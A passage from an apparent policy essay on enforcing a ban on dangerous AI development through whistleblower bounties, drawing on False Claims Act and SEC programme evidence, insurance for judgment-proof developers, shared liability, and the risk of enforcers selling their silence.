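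The AI developer with a 50% chance of a $20 billion fine would pay $10 billion if it confessed. Kaplow and Shavell advise making the discount smaller as evidence against the offender builds. If an insider's tip had already raised the chance of punishment to 90%, the developer should pay $18 billion. A company whose staff might report it would therefore do best to confess early, which is also when a confession is most useful, because the government might still stop the project.

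Hanson proposes a similar discount for offenders who turn themselves in quickly. Neither version lets the offender collect the bounty, and Landes and Posner's example of a thief shows why. The thief steals $10 at a time, has a 1% chance of being caught each time, and faces a $1,000 fine. If the thief can always confess just before capture and collect the whole fine as a reward, he loses only the $10 he has to return, an average of 10 cents a theft. Banning offenders from claiming bounties only partly solves this, since a thief can ask a friend to make the report. Setting the bounty well below the fine helps more, because a friend's report would then return at most $100 million to the AI developer, out of $20.1 billion.

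Kaplow and Shavell also consider why many offenders don't confess. Discounts are often too small, and some people don't know that they have broken a rule or underestimate the risk of punishment. Others know that they are unusually hard to catch. This last group is a serious problem for AI. A developer that had told only five people about a violation might put its chance of punishment at 10%. It would then expect to lose $2 billion by staying quiet, so it would not pay $10 billion to confess. The discount would mostly attract companies whose staff were likely to report them anyway.

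A ban would also need stricter terms for confession than those in Kaplow and Shavell's model. In their model, a person who confesses pays a sum that works like a tax on the harmful act, so people who gain enough from the act will commit it and pay. A rich AI company could treat the $10 billion as the price of a licence. To prevent this, the government would have to reserve the discount for companies that stopped the project and gave up the AI model.

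## What the SEC programme and the False Claims Act have achieved

The United States has some evidence on how many insiders will talk for money and how many companies will obey a rule because they fear an insider. Economic models cannot supply these numbers. Congress gave the False Claims Act its modern rewards in 1986, and the SEC programme began in 2011. Each has brought in billions of dollars. It is harder to estimate how much fraud they have prevented, but a ban on dangerous AI development would need to prevent violations.

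### Money recovered under the False Claims Act

Relators filed 31 qui tam suits in fiscal year 1987 and a record 1,297 in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*. Health care produced most of the money in 2025 but only about a third of the new suits. Recent growth has come mainly from suits outside health care and defence, which rose from 324 in 2023 to 798 in 2025.

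| | Fiscal year 2025 | Since October 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Qui tam suits filed | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| Settlements and judgments in suits the government joined | $3.05 billion | $53.1 billion |
| Settlements and judgments in suits it declined | $2.29 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Settlements and judgments without a relator | $1.55 billion | $24.7 billion |
| Relators' share | $330 million | $10.0 billion |

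Relators started the cases that produced 71% of the money recovered under the FCA since 1986. Suits that the government joined produced 87% of the money from those cases, partly because the government chose the strongest ones. Even so, private people have mostly used the FCA to bring information to public lawyers. Its record therefore provides much less evidence for Hanson's scheme, in which private enforcers would also prosecute.

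Declined suits seem to have done much better in 2025, when they produced 43% of the qui tam total. Before then, they had brought in more than $1 billion in a year only once, in 2022. But about $2.8 billion of the year's $6.9 billion comes from three verdicts that are under appeal, according to Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The Anti-Fraud Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers, also warns in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) that the government has yet to collect on some large judgments, including a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Without the three verdicts, the total would be about $4.1 billion, still well above the $3.1 billion of 2024.

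Relators' awards fell by 31% in this record year. Paul Hastings' *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025* says this is likely because the government had not yet awarded many of the shares. Because relators' shares depend on what the government collects, those who won the biggest verdicts may wait years for their money or get nothing.

The typical reward is also much smaller than the ones that make headlines. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, examined almost 6,000 completed qui tam suits. Most health care suits recovered nothing, and the median one took 2.6 years. Among successful health care suits, the median recovery was $1.5 million and the median payment to the relator was $250,000. That amount would hardly tempt a highly paid AI engineer, though a hospital clerk might find it worth the trouble.

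The scheme is cheap for the government, though. Leder-Luis estimates that federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on relators' health care suits in 2018, when those suits brought in $2.0 billion. All federal work against health care fraud and abuse cost $2.04 billion that year. The estimate leaves out what relators and targets spent on lawyers, because nobody publishes those figures.

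### Money awarded by the SEC

The SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). It awarded another $60 million in 2025 and, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026), $158 million in 2026, bringing the total to about $2.4 billion. The amounts vary a great deal from year to year.

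Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents informants, puts the sanctions from successful cases at more than $6.5 billion. That figure is probably out of date or leaves out related cases that other authorities brought. Awards total $2.4 billion and cannot exceed 30% of the money collected, so the authorities must have collected at least $8 billion.

A few people have received much of the money. The largest award, in 2023, was $279 million, and the ten largest on the SEC's list add up to more than a third of everything it has awarded. For an AI insider with a highly paid job, the chance of an enormous award may matter more than the size of a typical one. The SEC programme shows that a government will pay such sums.

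About 62% of the people who received SEC awards in fiscal year 2024 were insiders. The other 38% were outsiders, a group that can include investors and competitors. Outsiders can study the accounts that listed companies publish, but they would have far less information about a training run that an AI company kept secret.

It is also unclear how much of the money the SEC would have collected without whistleblowers. Of the 47 people it rewarded in 2024, 27 caused it to open an investigation or examination. The other 20 contributed to investigations that were already open. Their help may have been valuable, but the SEC already suspected wrongdoing.

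### Whether paying informants deters fraud

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said in the SEC (2026) announcement of its annual enforcement results that enforcement actions and financial remedies "are not the only or most telling measures" of success. For example, a bounty can halve fraud without changing the number of cases. Suppose 1,000 companies commit fraud and the government catches 10% of them, which makes 100 cases. It then introduces a bounty that doubles the chance of being caught and deters half the companies. The government now catches 20% of the remaining 500, which is still 100 cases. If the bounty had deterred nobody, the government would have had 200 cases and appeared more successful.

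Researchers therefore need a way to measure fraud without relying on the cases that are caught. Leder-Luis used spending by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. If a lawsuit makes hospitals stop a fraudulent kind of billing, Medicare should spend less on it, including at hospitals that nobody sued.

Leder-Luis studied four groups of lawsuits, each with settlements of more than $100 million. To estimate what Medicare would have spent without the suits, Leder-Luis built a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other spending that had been growing in the same way before the first suit. The mixture was made up of spending on other kinds of care for the first three groups, and of spending at hospitals in states where no relator had sued over the practice for the fourth. Fraudulent billing often grows unusually fast, so Leder-Luis also used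 types of care that had grown that fast a few years earlier or later, and shifted their spending data in time to match. The estimated saving is the gap between the mixture and actual spending over the five years after the first suit.

| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated costs to get extra payments for expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
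| Botox's maker promoted it for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Hospitals kept spine patients overnight unnecessarily | $214 million | $281 million |
| Hospitals admitted other patients unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.22 billion |

The four groups of large, successful suits together saved an estimated $18.9 billion, about ten times what the targets paid. They account for about 7% of the money from relators' health care settlements. Leder-Luis points out that the estimate does not compare the False Claims Act with having no such law, in which case government investigators might have caught some of the same frauds. Advocates of private enforcement have emphasised the estimate, and *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, overstates its scope by presenting the paper as quantifying the value of the Act.

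More than 90% of the saving comes from the first row. The other three groups saved about $1.5 billion on settlements of $1.0 billion, which is still worthwhile but much less striking. In the first row, hospitals were exploiting a formula that Medicare replaced in 2004, a little over a year after the first suit. The new formula could have reduced the payments by itself, although the lawsuit may have contributed to the change.

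The size of the saving also depends on how fast fraudulent spending would have grown. For the main estimate, Leder-Luis assumes that the extra payments to hospitals would have risen steadily for another five years. If all four kinds of spending had stayed flat, the total saving would be $5.56 billion. Another version of the analysis, which adjusts for changes that affected all the spending in a given month, gives $27.6 billion. Even the lowest figure is almost three times the settlements, so the finding that these suits saved more than they recovered looks solid.

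The Botox case shows that a large recovery can bring no deterrence. Its maker, Allergan, paid $600 million over claims that it had promoted the drug for headaches and told doctors to disguise this in their bills. About two months later, the US drug regulator approved Botox for migraines. Spending then ran slightly higher than the synthetic control predicted, because much of what the relators had called fraud had become legal.

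Leder-Luis's estimates may also be too low, because they leave out hospitals that gave up unrelated frauds for fear of a relator, and they stop after five years, although some of the frauds might have gone on for decades. Leder-Luis also found no evidence that the spine surgery suits harmed patients, which was a reasonable worry because hospitals afraid of being sued might refuse necessary care.

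The SEC programme is harder to test because it applied to every listed American company at nearly the same time, which left no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, found one through state versions of the False Claims Act. In some states, a person can earn a reward for exposing accounting fraud at a company in which the state's pension fund has invested, so these companies already faced paid informants before the SEC programme began. If rewards deter fraud, the SEC programme should have had a bigger effect on companies where informants could not already earn them.

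Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that these companies' scores on a measure of likely accounting fraud fell by up to 22% relative to the others. Berger and Lee think managers probably tightened their internal controls to find and correct fraud before an informant reported it. Lee's earlier doctoral thesis compared companies as states adopted these laws between 1987 and 2010, and found that exposure to one reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

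This is the best evidence that a bounty can change how a whole industry behaves, including companies that nobody reports. But a score is only an estimate of fraud, and it could fall if managers became better at hiding it. Pension funds also don't choose companies at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that affected fraud after the financial crisis.

Investors seem to have expected the SEC programme to do more good than harm. *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions* (Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman, 2015) examined share prices at the time of 21 events connected with the new rules. American companies' shares did better than those of foreign companies, which the rules did not cover. This is useful evidence against the complaint that paid informants would burden honest firms, but share prices reflect only what investors expected.

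None of this work isolates the effect of the money. The SEC programme also introduced protection from retaliation and an office to handle tips, and the state laws also let people take legal action themselves. A government that copied only the bounty might get a smaller effect. But the effects of 7% and 22% came from rewards that were modest compared with those in the AI proposals, and nobody knows what a bounty of $100 million for every successful report would do.

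### How dangerous AI development differs from fraud

Fraud against the government begins with a bill, and the government keeps these bills, so Leder-Luis could look for the effects of lawsuits in billions of Medicare claims. By contrast, the developer and its suppliers hold most of the records of a frontier training run, and there may be no record if a company skips a safety test.

Medicare has to rely on what doctors and hospitals report, because neither patients nor officials can easily tell whether a treatment was necessary. Similarly, a regulator would often have to rely on what AI developers report. Informants have been valuable in health care because they know things the government cannot see, and this is the best reason to expect them to be valuable in AI.

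Fraud also causes a loss that a court can count. In Leder-Luis's model, a relator and their lawyer sue if

π × s × R > C

where π is the chance of winning, s is the relator's share, R is the amount recovered and C is the cost of suing, including any damage to the relator's career. With a 50% chance of winning 20% of $10 million, it is worth suing if the cost is below $1 million. Under the FCA, R depends on how much the target has already overcharged. A reckless AI project that has not yet hurt anyone has caused no such loss, and three times nothing is still nothing.

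A legislature could avoid this problem by setting a fine for the dangerous act itself, though the size of the fine would be hard to choose. For health care, Leder-Luis suggests instead giving relators a share of the value of the future fraud that their suits prevent. That could work for a kind of billing that Medicare can track every month, but not for a disaster that never happened, because nobody could tell whether the report had prevented it.

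Developers that sell to the government are a partial exception. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* describes cases against contractors that knowingly broke the cybersecurity requirements attached to their work. The government could also write AI safety requirements into its contracts, and a developer that billed it while knowingly breaking them would risk a qui tam suit. AI insiders could then earn a bounty without a new bounty law. This would not cover a developer with no federal contracts, or a danger the contract did not mention.

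Most of the money recovered under the FCA comes from businesses that can afford to pay and need to stay on good terms with the government. A hospital company that breaks its settlement risks exclusion from Medicare, which could cost it far more than the fine. The leading AI companies could also pay large fines, and some of them value their government contracts, but a small group with a copied model would probably have neither the money to pay such fines nor government contracts to lose.

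Another reason suing over fraud saves money is that the fraud is repeated. Almost all the savings in Leder-Luis's study came from bills that hospitals would otherwise have kept sending. A penalty against one hospital chain also warned hundreds of others. Ordinary AI safety rules could work like this, because a company that neglects testing for one model will probably do so again for the next, and its rivals will notice if it has to pay a penalty. A ban is different if a single violation could cause a disaster, because a penalty that deters others would then come too late.

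Finally, a company can pay back stolen money, so the government can still recover something useful after the 2.6 years a typical case takes. Fraud also does harm that is not financial, and Leder-Luis and Malani (2025) note in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* that it distorts the care providers give. But if a developer releases a dangerous model, a fine 2.6 years later cannot recall the copies that others already have.

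An informant's tip sometimes stops a violation much sooner than that. The SEC paid about $2 million to someone whose tip about an ongoing investment fraud helped to limit investors' losses. For AI, the equivalent would be a tip to an agency with emergency powers, such as those in the SAFE AI Act outline. The bounty would bring in the information, but preventing the harm would depend on how quickly the agency acted.

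Even a successful anti-fraud programme leaves a lot of fraud. In 2017, three decades after Congress strengthened the FCA, Medicare's main programme made an estimated $48 billion of improper payments, about 8% of its spending, though many of these were honest mistakes or missing paperwork. Paying informants can still be an excellent bargain for Medicare, because every dollar saved is worth having even if much fraud continues. But advocates of an AI ban need nearly everyone to obey it. A bounty that reduced violations by 22% would make a disaster less likely but would fall far short of the near-certain enforcement that Extinction Bounties predicts.

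## Insurance and targets that cannot pay

A fine deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose an AI company with $2 billion in assets would be fined $20 billion for breaking a rule. The fine would bankrupt the company, but so would a fine of $2 billion, so its owners can ignore the other $18 billion when they decide whether to break the rule. With a 50% chance of punishment, they expect to lose $1 billion rather than $10 billion. A violation that would earn them $3 billion is therefore worth the risk, however large the fine.

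Economists use the term "judgment-proof" for a target that cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that when people are judgment-proof, too many of them take up risky activities, and those who do take too little care. For example, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on safety.

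The second effect is weaker when people can avoid liability by meeting a clear standard. If the AI company can avoid the fine by running $100 million of safety tests, it will run them as long as skipping them carries more than a 5% chance of losing its $2 billion. A ban is harder to enforce against a poor target, because obeying it means giving up all the profit from the model.

A disaster makes the problem much worse. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to avoid doing even more harm. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to impose or collect a fine. The developer therefore has to be fined for the risky act itself, before a disaster happens. That fine would also be smaller ($20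 billion rather than $20 trillion in the earlier example), but it would still be ten times what the company in that example owns.

### Making someone else pay the fine

Hanson's solution is compulsory insurance, under which an insurer pays the fine if the offender cannot.

The insurance has to be compulsory because people whose assets fall furthest short of what they could owe have the least reason to buy it. In one of Shavell's examples, someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, and seven-tenths of the premium goes on losses they would never have had to bear. For the AI company it would be nine-tenths. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* nevertheless says that not everyone needs to be made to buy cover. It leaves open whether software engineers should be, and predicts that they would be cautious enough to buy it anyway. An engineer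 might well insure a house and some savings against a false accusation, but nobody with $1 million to lose would choose to pay for $20 billion of cover.

A government that made insurance compulsory would also have to let insurers pay. Many legal systems bar insurance against punitive fines or deliberate wrongdoing, because a penalty that someone else pays may not deter. Shavell notes that American insurance contracts may be void if they cover conduct that violates public policy, and that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether. Insurers can also refuse claims from clients who acted recklessly, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

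Nearly every violation of a ban would be deliberate, because nobody trains a frontier model by accident, and an ordinary insurance policy would not pay for a deliberate violation. This is a serious obstacle to using insurance to enforce the ban. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* answers that insurers would protect honest clients from ruinous accusations and rare accidents, and would not shield criminals. But a guilty company would then have only its own $2 billion to pay with, which is the problem that insurance was supposed to solve. A legislature could require insurers to pay even for deliberate violations, as Hanson's scheme does, but some insurers might then refuse to cover AI companies at all.

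Extinction Bounties would count that as a success, because enforcers would know to investigate any company that had lost its insurer. This seems right, provided insurers had to announce when they dropped a client.

If insurers offered cover, the premium could restore much of the deterrence. If a company has a 1% chance each year of incurring the $20 billion fine, its insurer needs about $200 million a year to break even. At 10%, the premium would be $2 billion, which is everything the company owns, so the company would have to change its plans. Through its premiums, the company would in effect pay the whole fine in instalments, whether or not anyone caught it. This works only if the insurer can tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

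### Whether insurers can act as regulators

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can do this. They look at insurance against cyberattacks. In 2012, American officials hoped this insurance would spread good security practices, because insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts to customers who took them. Instead, most insurers came to base premiums on a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before.

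Cyber insurers had little reliable data, because companies kept many attacks quiet and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took the industry by surprise. Insurers also relied on long questionnaires, which missed many security gaps. For example, a company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as hard to assess, since even its developers don't agree on how to make it safe.

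Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, replies that every new risk starts without data. Nuclear insurers had very little data in the 1970s, but their estimate of one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one for every 20,000 years. AI systems are also much cheaper to test than reactors. A crude premium can still do some good, because a company that does more of a risky activity pays more, even if its insurer cannot tell how carefully it works.

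Insurers in a bounty scheme would have one advantage over nuclear and cyber insurers. The law would fix the fine, so they would need to estimate only the chance of a conviction. Under a ban, they would need to know only whether their client was training a model, not whether the model was dangerous. An insurer should be able to check this if the client lets it see how its chips are used, whereas judging whether a client has tested a model properly is much harder.

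In Shavell's model, the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can see how careful their clients are. If they can, clients take the right amount of care, but if they can't, clients become less careful than they would have been without insurance, which economists call moral hazard. For example, an electricity company with $200 million and no insurance has $200 million to lose in an accident. If the law makes it buy $1 billion of cover, it may spend less on inspections and training, because its insurer would cover the loss and never notice the cuts.

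Insurers' historical successes fit this pattern. Trout credits them with encouraging brick buildings in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, paying for electrical safety standards, and funding the crash ratings that helped make cars safer. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. An inspector can see a brick wall or a guard on a machine. Cyber insurers have also improved recently. They scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some precautions that every customer must take. This weakens the sceptics' case, but scanning for known security flaws is still far simpler than judging whether a new AI model is safe.

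Extinction Bounties predicts that clients would volunteer for monitoring. A client with nothing to hide would share its access logs to get a lower premium. The clients who refused would then look more suspicious and pay more, which would push the honest ones among them to share their logs too.

But insurers may prefer to keep no records, as the commenter on Hanson's summary feared, and cyber insurance gives this worry some support. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers may avoid collecting details of an attack because people suing the customer could obtain them. Trout adds that insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the customer. Trout proposes requiring companies by law to disclose incidents, which worked for data breaches. A bounty scheme would need a similar rule for insurers' records.

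Even an insurer that has priced the risk correctly may be unable to pay if many clients suffer losses at the same time. AI clients might, because many businesses depend on the same few models, and a fault in one could spread through many industries, as Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) note in *AI Governance through Markets*. Fines could also coincide. If a court decided that a common way of training models broke the law, five developers with the same insurer could owe $100 billion between them. By comparison, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, after which they limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in.

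### What insurers cover now

Insurers are mostly trying to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has written three exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. Together they exclude injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation. A lawyer quoted by Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, says more and more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them. According to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, most policies still do not mention AI, which leaves customers unsure whether they are covered.

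In October 2026, the head of the insurance broker Marsh said that few customers had made claims so far and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Insurers therefore seem to be reacting less to losses than to their inability to predict them. Several start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), are trying to fill the gap with specialist cover.

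Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). Its insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is less than a tenth of the $20 billion fine. A government that required AI companies to buy enough insurance to pay that fine today might therefore be banning them from operating. If it wanted only safer development, it would first have to help create the insurance market.

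Very rich companies can also set up a subsidiary to insure them. Trout says Google and Microsoft already do this, but points out that such an insurer is not independent enough to restrain its owner. It also adds no money from outside the group. A law that accepted this kind of insurance would let the richest developers avoid outside monitoring.

### Prosecution associations in England

Insurance and private enforcement have worked together before. Until the mid-nineteenth century, England had no national police force, and victims of crime usually had to prosecute offenders themselves. A case in the higher courts cost at least £20, or more than 200 days' summer wages for a farm labourer. Many victims did nothing or accepted a payment from the offender. *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England* (Koyama, 2012) describes how property owners responded by forming clubs, perhaps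 as many as 4,000 between 1750 and 1850.

Members of prosecution associations paid into a common fund, which helped with the cost of prosecuting anyone who robbed them. Some associations also compensated members for stolen property. The associations advertised rewards in local newspapers and normally paid only after a conviction. An 1832 advertisement offered ten guineas for the thief of a waggon horse. It also promised the money, and help in getting a pardon, to any accomplice who turned in the others. The association at Tanworth expelled members who made private deals with offenders.

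Some associations seem to have been effective. The one at Barnet, north of London, ran its own patrol and went from 22 prosecutions in its first year to two by 1828. Its secretary credited deterrence, though members of a parliamentary inquiry wondered whether the thieves had moved to neighbouring parishes. In Hammersmith, members stopped paying regularly once robberies became less common, and their association collapsed. Non-members benefited from the patrols without paying, so associations relied on annual dinners, the good opinion of neighbours and fines for missing meetings. Most recruited only within two to six miles, and most disappeared after the police arrived.

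These clubs are an encouraging precedent for combining insurance with bounties, but they insured victims, so they had good reason to want thieves convicted. The insurers in Hanson's scheme would cover offenders and would lose money from each conviction. The nearest equivalent of the clubs for AI would be an association of people who might suffer from a disaster, which means everyone, and it would have a far worse free-rider problem than Hammersmith did.

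### Bonds, prison and shared liability

A government could instead require developers to deposit a bond before starting work, which they would forfeit if they broke the rules. This removes any doubt about payment, but a bond as large as the fine would exclude all but the richest companies. Shavell makes this objection to a similar policy, requiring firms to have a minimum level of assets. Suppose a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage, but accidents are so rare that the expected damage is only $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude firms that would gladly pay the $100,000. Bonds suit a system in which developers need a licence, but they are of little use for enforcing a complete ban, since nobody would deposit one before doing something illegal.

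Extinction Bounties proposes prison for people who still owe money on their fines after losing all their assets. Prison can deter people who have few assets, and AI researchers with good careers would probably fear it more than bankruptcy. The paper also suggests that prisoners could work remotely to pay off their fines, but an engineer who earned $1 million a year in prison for 20 years would pay off only a thousandth of a $20 billion fine.

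Prison produces no money for the enforcer. Extinction Bounties proposes that the convicted person pay the bounty directly, so an enforcer who exposed a penniless group would get almost nothing. A public fund like the SEC's could solve this. Taxpayers might have to top it up, but a bounty of $100 million would be cheap if it prevented a disaster.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the rest of the industry should cover the shortfall. A formula based on computing power, model size and revenue would set each company's share, so that riskier companies would owe more. The proposal follows the American system of guaranty associations, in which insurance companies jointly cover the debts of one that fails.

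Friedman designed this for damages after a catastrophe, but a legislature could extend it to fines. If the company with $2 billion incurred a $20 billion fine, three equally risky rivals would owe $6 billion each. They would have a strong reason to prevent the violation, and they understand the technology better than any regulator. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, share safety tools and perhaps insure one another. Trout also favours an insurer that AI companies would own jointly, as does AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that it enforce standards and review members' accidents. American nuclear operators already have such an insurer for some of their risks.

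Companies may be less careful if their rivals have to help pay what they owe. Friedman's main safeguard is to make rivals pay only after the guilty company has spent everything it has. That company still has as much to lose, so the moral hazard is small. Friedman would consider exceptions for a company whose collapse might be dangerous, for example because a less scrupulous rival could buy its technology. Any company that expected an exception would have less to fear from breaking the rules.

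Combining shared liability with bounties creates a harder problem, because rivals that wanted to prevent a violation would want nobody to prove it once it had happened. A rival that reported evidence would owe $6 billion and collect only a $100 million bounty. The government could restore the incentive to report by excusing the first company that comes forward from paying its share. The rival's employees could still report for the bounty, since they would not personally owe the $6 billion, but they might worry about harming their employer and the value of their stock.

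## Payments for silence between enforcers and targets

An enforcer with proof of a violation can report it to the government for the bounty or sell their silence to the target, which may pay more. Extinction Bounties gives the example of a laboratory that secretly trains a dangerous AI model. The fine is $50 million and the bounty is $10 million, so the laboratory offers the enforcer $15 million to keep quiet.

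### How many people a target can afford to silence

Suppose the enforcer has an 80% chance of proving the violation. On average, reporting it would then earn the enforcer $8 million and cost the laboratory $40 million. Any payment for silence between these amounts leaves both better off. If they agree on the midpoint, the enforcer gets $24 million, three times the average reward for reporting, and the laboratory saves an average of $16 million.

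The prospect of paying a bribe still deters some violations. A laboratory that hoped to make $20 million from its model would not train it if it expected to pay $24 million for silence, though one that hoped to make $30 million would. Who receives the offender's money may not matter much for many ordinary crimes, but it matters a great deal for a dangerous AI project, because when the money buys an enforcer's silence, the government never hears about the project and cannot stop it.

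Silence costs the laboratory more when more people have the evidence. Each of them could report alone and expect $8 million, so each needs at least that much to stay quiet. Paying five people would cost $40 million, which is as much as the laboratory expects to lose in court. Paying a sixth would bring the total to $48 million, and the laboratory would do better to go to court.

The largest number of people a target can afford to silence is therefore

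n = F / B

where F is the fine and B is the bounty. The chance of proof makes no difference, because it reduces the enforcer's expected gain and the target's expected loss in the same proportion.

Raising the fine makes bribery easier unless the bounty rises too. The AI developer in the earlier example faced a fine of $20.1 billion and a bounty of $100 million, so it could afford to silence 201 people, which might be everyone who knew about the violation. A company can also protect itself by telling fewer people about a violation. If only three people knew, their silence would cost as little as $24 million.

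Threats of retaliation further reduce what a laboratory must pay for silence. An insider who expected to lose $5 million in pay by reporting would make a net gain of only $3 million, so the laboratory could afford to silence 13 such people instead of five. Laws against retaliation therefore also make bribery more expensive.

### Friendly informers

A government could raise the bounty to $50 million so that no bribe would benefit both sides. An enforcer would then expect $40 million from reporting, as much as the laboratory expected to lose. But the laboratory could now ask a friend to report it, then pay the fine and get the whole $50 million back from the friend.

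| Bounty | Payment each person needs to stay silent | Most people the laboratory can afford to silence | Laboratory's loss if a friend reports it and returns the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.8 million | 50 | $49 million |
| $10 million | $8 million | 5 | $40 million |
| $25 million | $20 million | 2 | $25 million |
| $50 million | $40 million | 1 | Nothing |

Hanson recognised this trade-off in an early post on Overcoming Bias, where he wrote that keeping bounties near fines avoids many problems but that a gap makes deterrence cheaper. Under a ban on AI development, bribery is probably the greater danger, because a friend's report at least tells the government about the project, which it can then shut down. This favours setting the bounty at a quarter or half of the fine, rather than the 0.5% in the developer's case. With a $20 billion fine, however, that would mean paying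 one person at least $5 billion, which few legislatures would accept.

A friendly report does more harm if it blocks a real one. In fifteenth-century England, a target that had already lost one popular action could use the result to defeat another over the same offence. A statute of Henry VII, reprinted in *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (Alexander, 1912), describes how offenders exploited this. Some arranged for a friend to sue them before anyone else. Others waited until an honest informer sued, and stalled that case while a friend brought a second one. The friend won through a confession or a sham trial, or signed a release, and the honest informer got nothing. Parliament complained that offenders had become bolder because informers could seldom enforce the law against them.

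The Collusive Actions Act 1488 let honest informers prove that an earlier suit was a sham and then recover the penalty as if that suit had never happened. As Alexander shows, it also threatened colluding offenders with two years in prison and stopped private releases from ending a case. The Act took effect in January 1489 and lasted until 1958, according to Wikipedia's article on it. The first remedy is clever because it pays enforcers to expose each other's sham suits. An AI bounty law could copy it by giving the bounty to anyone who proved that the first report came from a friend of the target.

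The FCA also favours whoever files first, but this trick would save the target less money under it. A relator receives at most 30% of the recovery, so a friend could return no more than that share of what the target paid.

### Hanson's case for keeping enforcers and insurers apart

In Hanson's fine-insured bounty scheme, the insurer pays the fine, so the insurer would usually be the one buying silence. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post on blackmail lists several reasons such deals might fail. Someone else may find the same evidence, or the enforcer may sell it to a rival. The enforcer may also be bluffing, or recording the conversation to use as proof of guilt. An enforcer who has taken one payment can come back for another, so the insurer has to spread the payments over time.

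Hanson concludes that enforcers would on average get much less than the full fine from these deals. They might still get more than the bounty, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the bounty low. If enforcers expected $24 million for each discovery instead of $8 million, competition would lead them to spend about three times as much looking for violations.

Hanson would therefore ban payments for silence and most contact between enforcers and insurers where the fine has to be much larger than the bounty, for example more than three times as large. The fine is five times the bounty for the laboratory and 201 times for the AI developer, so both would need the ban. Hanson thinks the ban would not be easy to enforce, but would be easier to enforce against competing bounty hunters than against police officers who protect one another.

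The ban would also make it harder to prevent crimes. An enforcer who sees that someone is about to break the law could otherwise sell a warning to that person's insurer, which would pay to avoid a fine. But if the law allowed such conversations, enforcers could use them as cover for selling silence about past violations. Hanson would give up on enforcers helping with prevention and rely on insurers to watch their own clients.

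That is a serious drawback in AI, where preventing a dangerous project matters far more than punishing it. A government could reduce this problem by paying a smaller bounty for proof that someone was preparing a violation. If it required enforcers to take this proof to a public agency, they would have no reason to speak to the insurer.

Hanson is less concerned about amateurs who find evidence by chance, and might let them sell their silence. They could evade a ban more easily than professionals, but their deals would waste few resources because they spend little on searching. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI. Most AI enforcers would be insiders, who are amateurs in this sense, and the main harm from their silence would be that a dangerous project continued. Their deals would also be the hardest to detect, because an employer talks to its staff every day and can disguise a bribe as a bonus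 or a promotion.

US federal law already makes it a crime to demand or accept money for not reporting a federal offence. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, which may not deter someone who could receive $24 million.

### Releases signed before a lawsuit

The False Claims Act makes it hard to buy silence once a relator has sued. The complaint stays under seal at first, so the government usually has the evidence before the target learns of the suit. The relator also needs written consent from the court and the Attorney General to drop the case, so a private payment alone will not end it.

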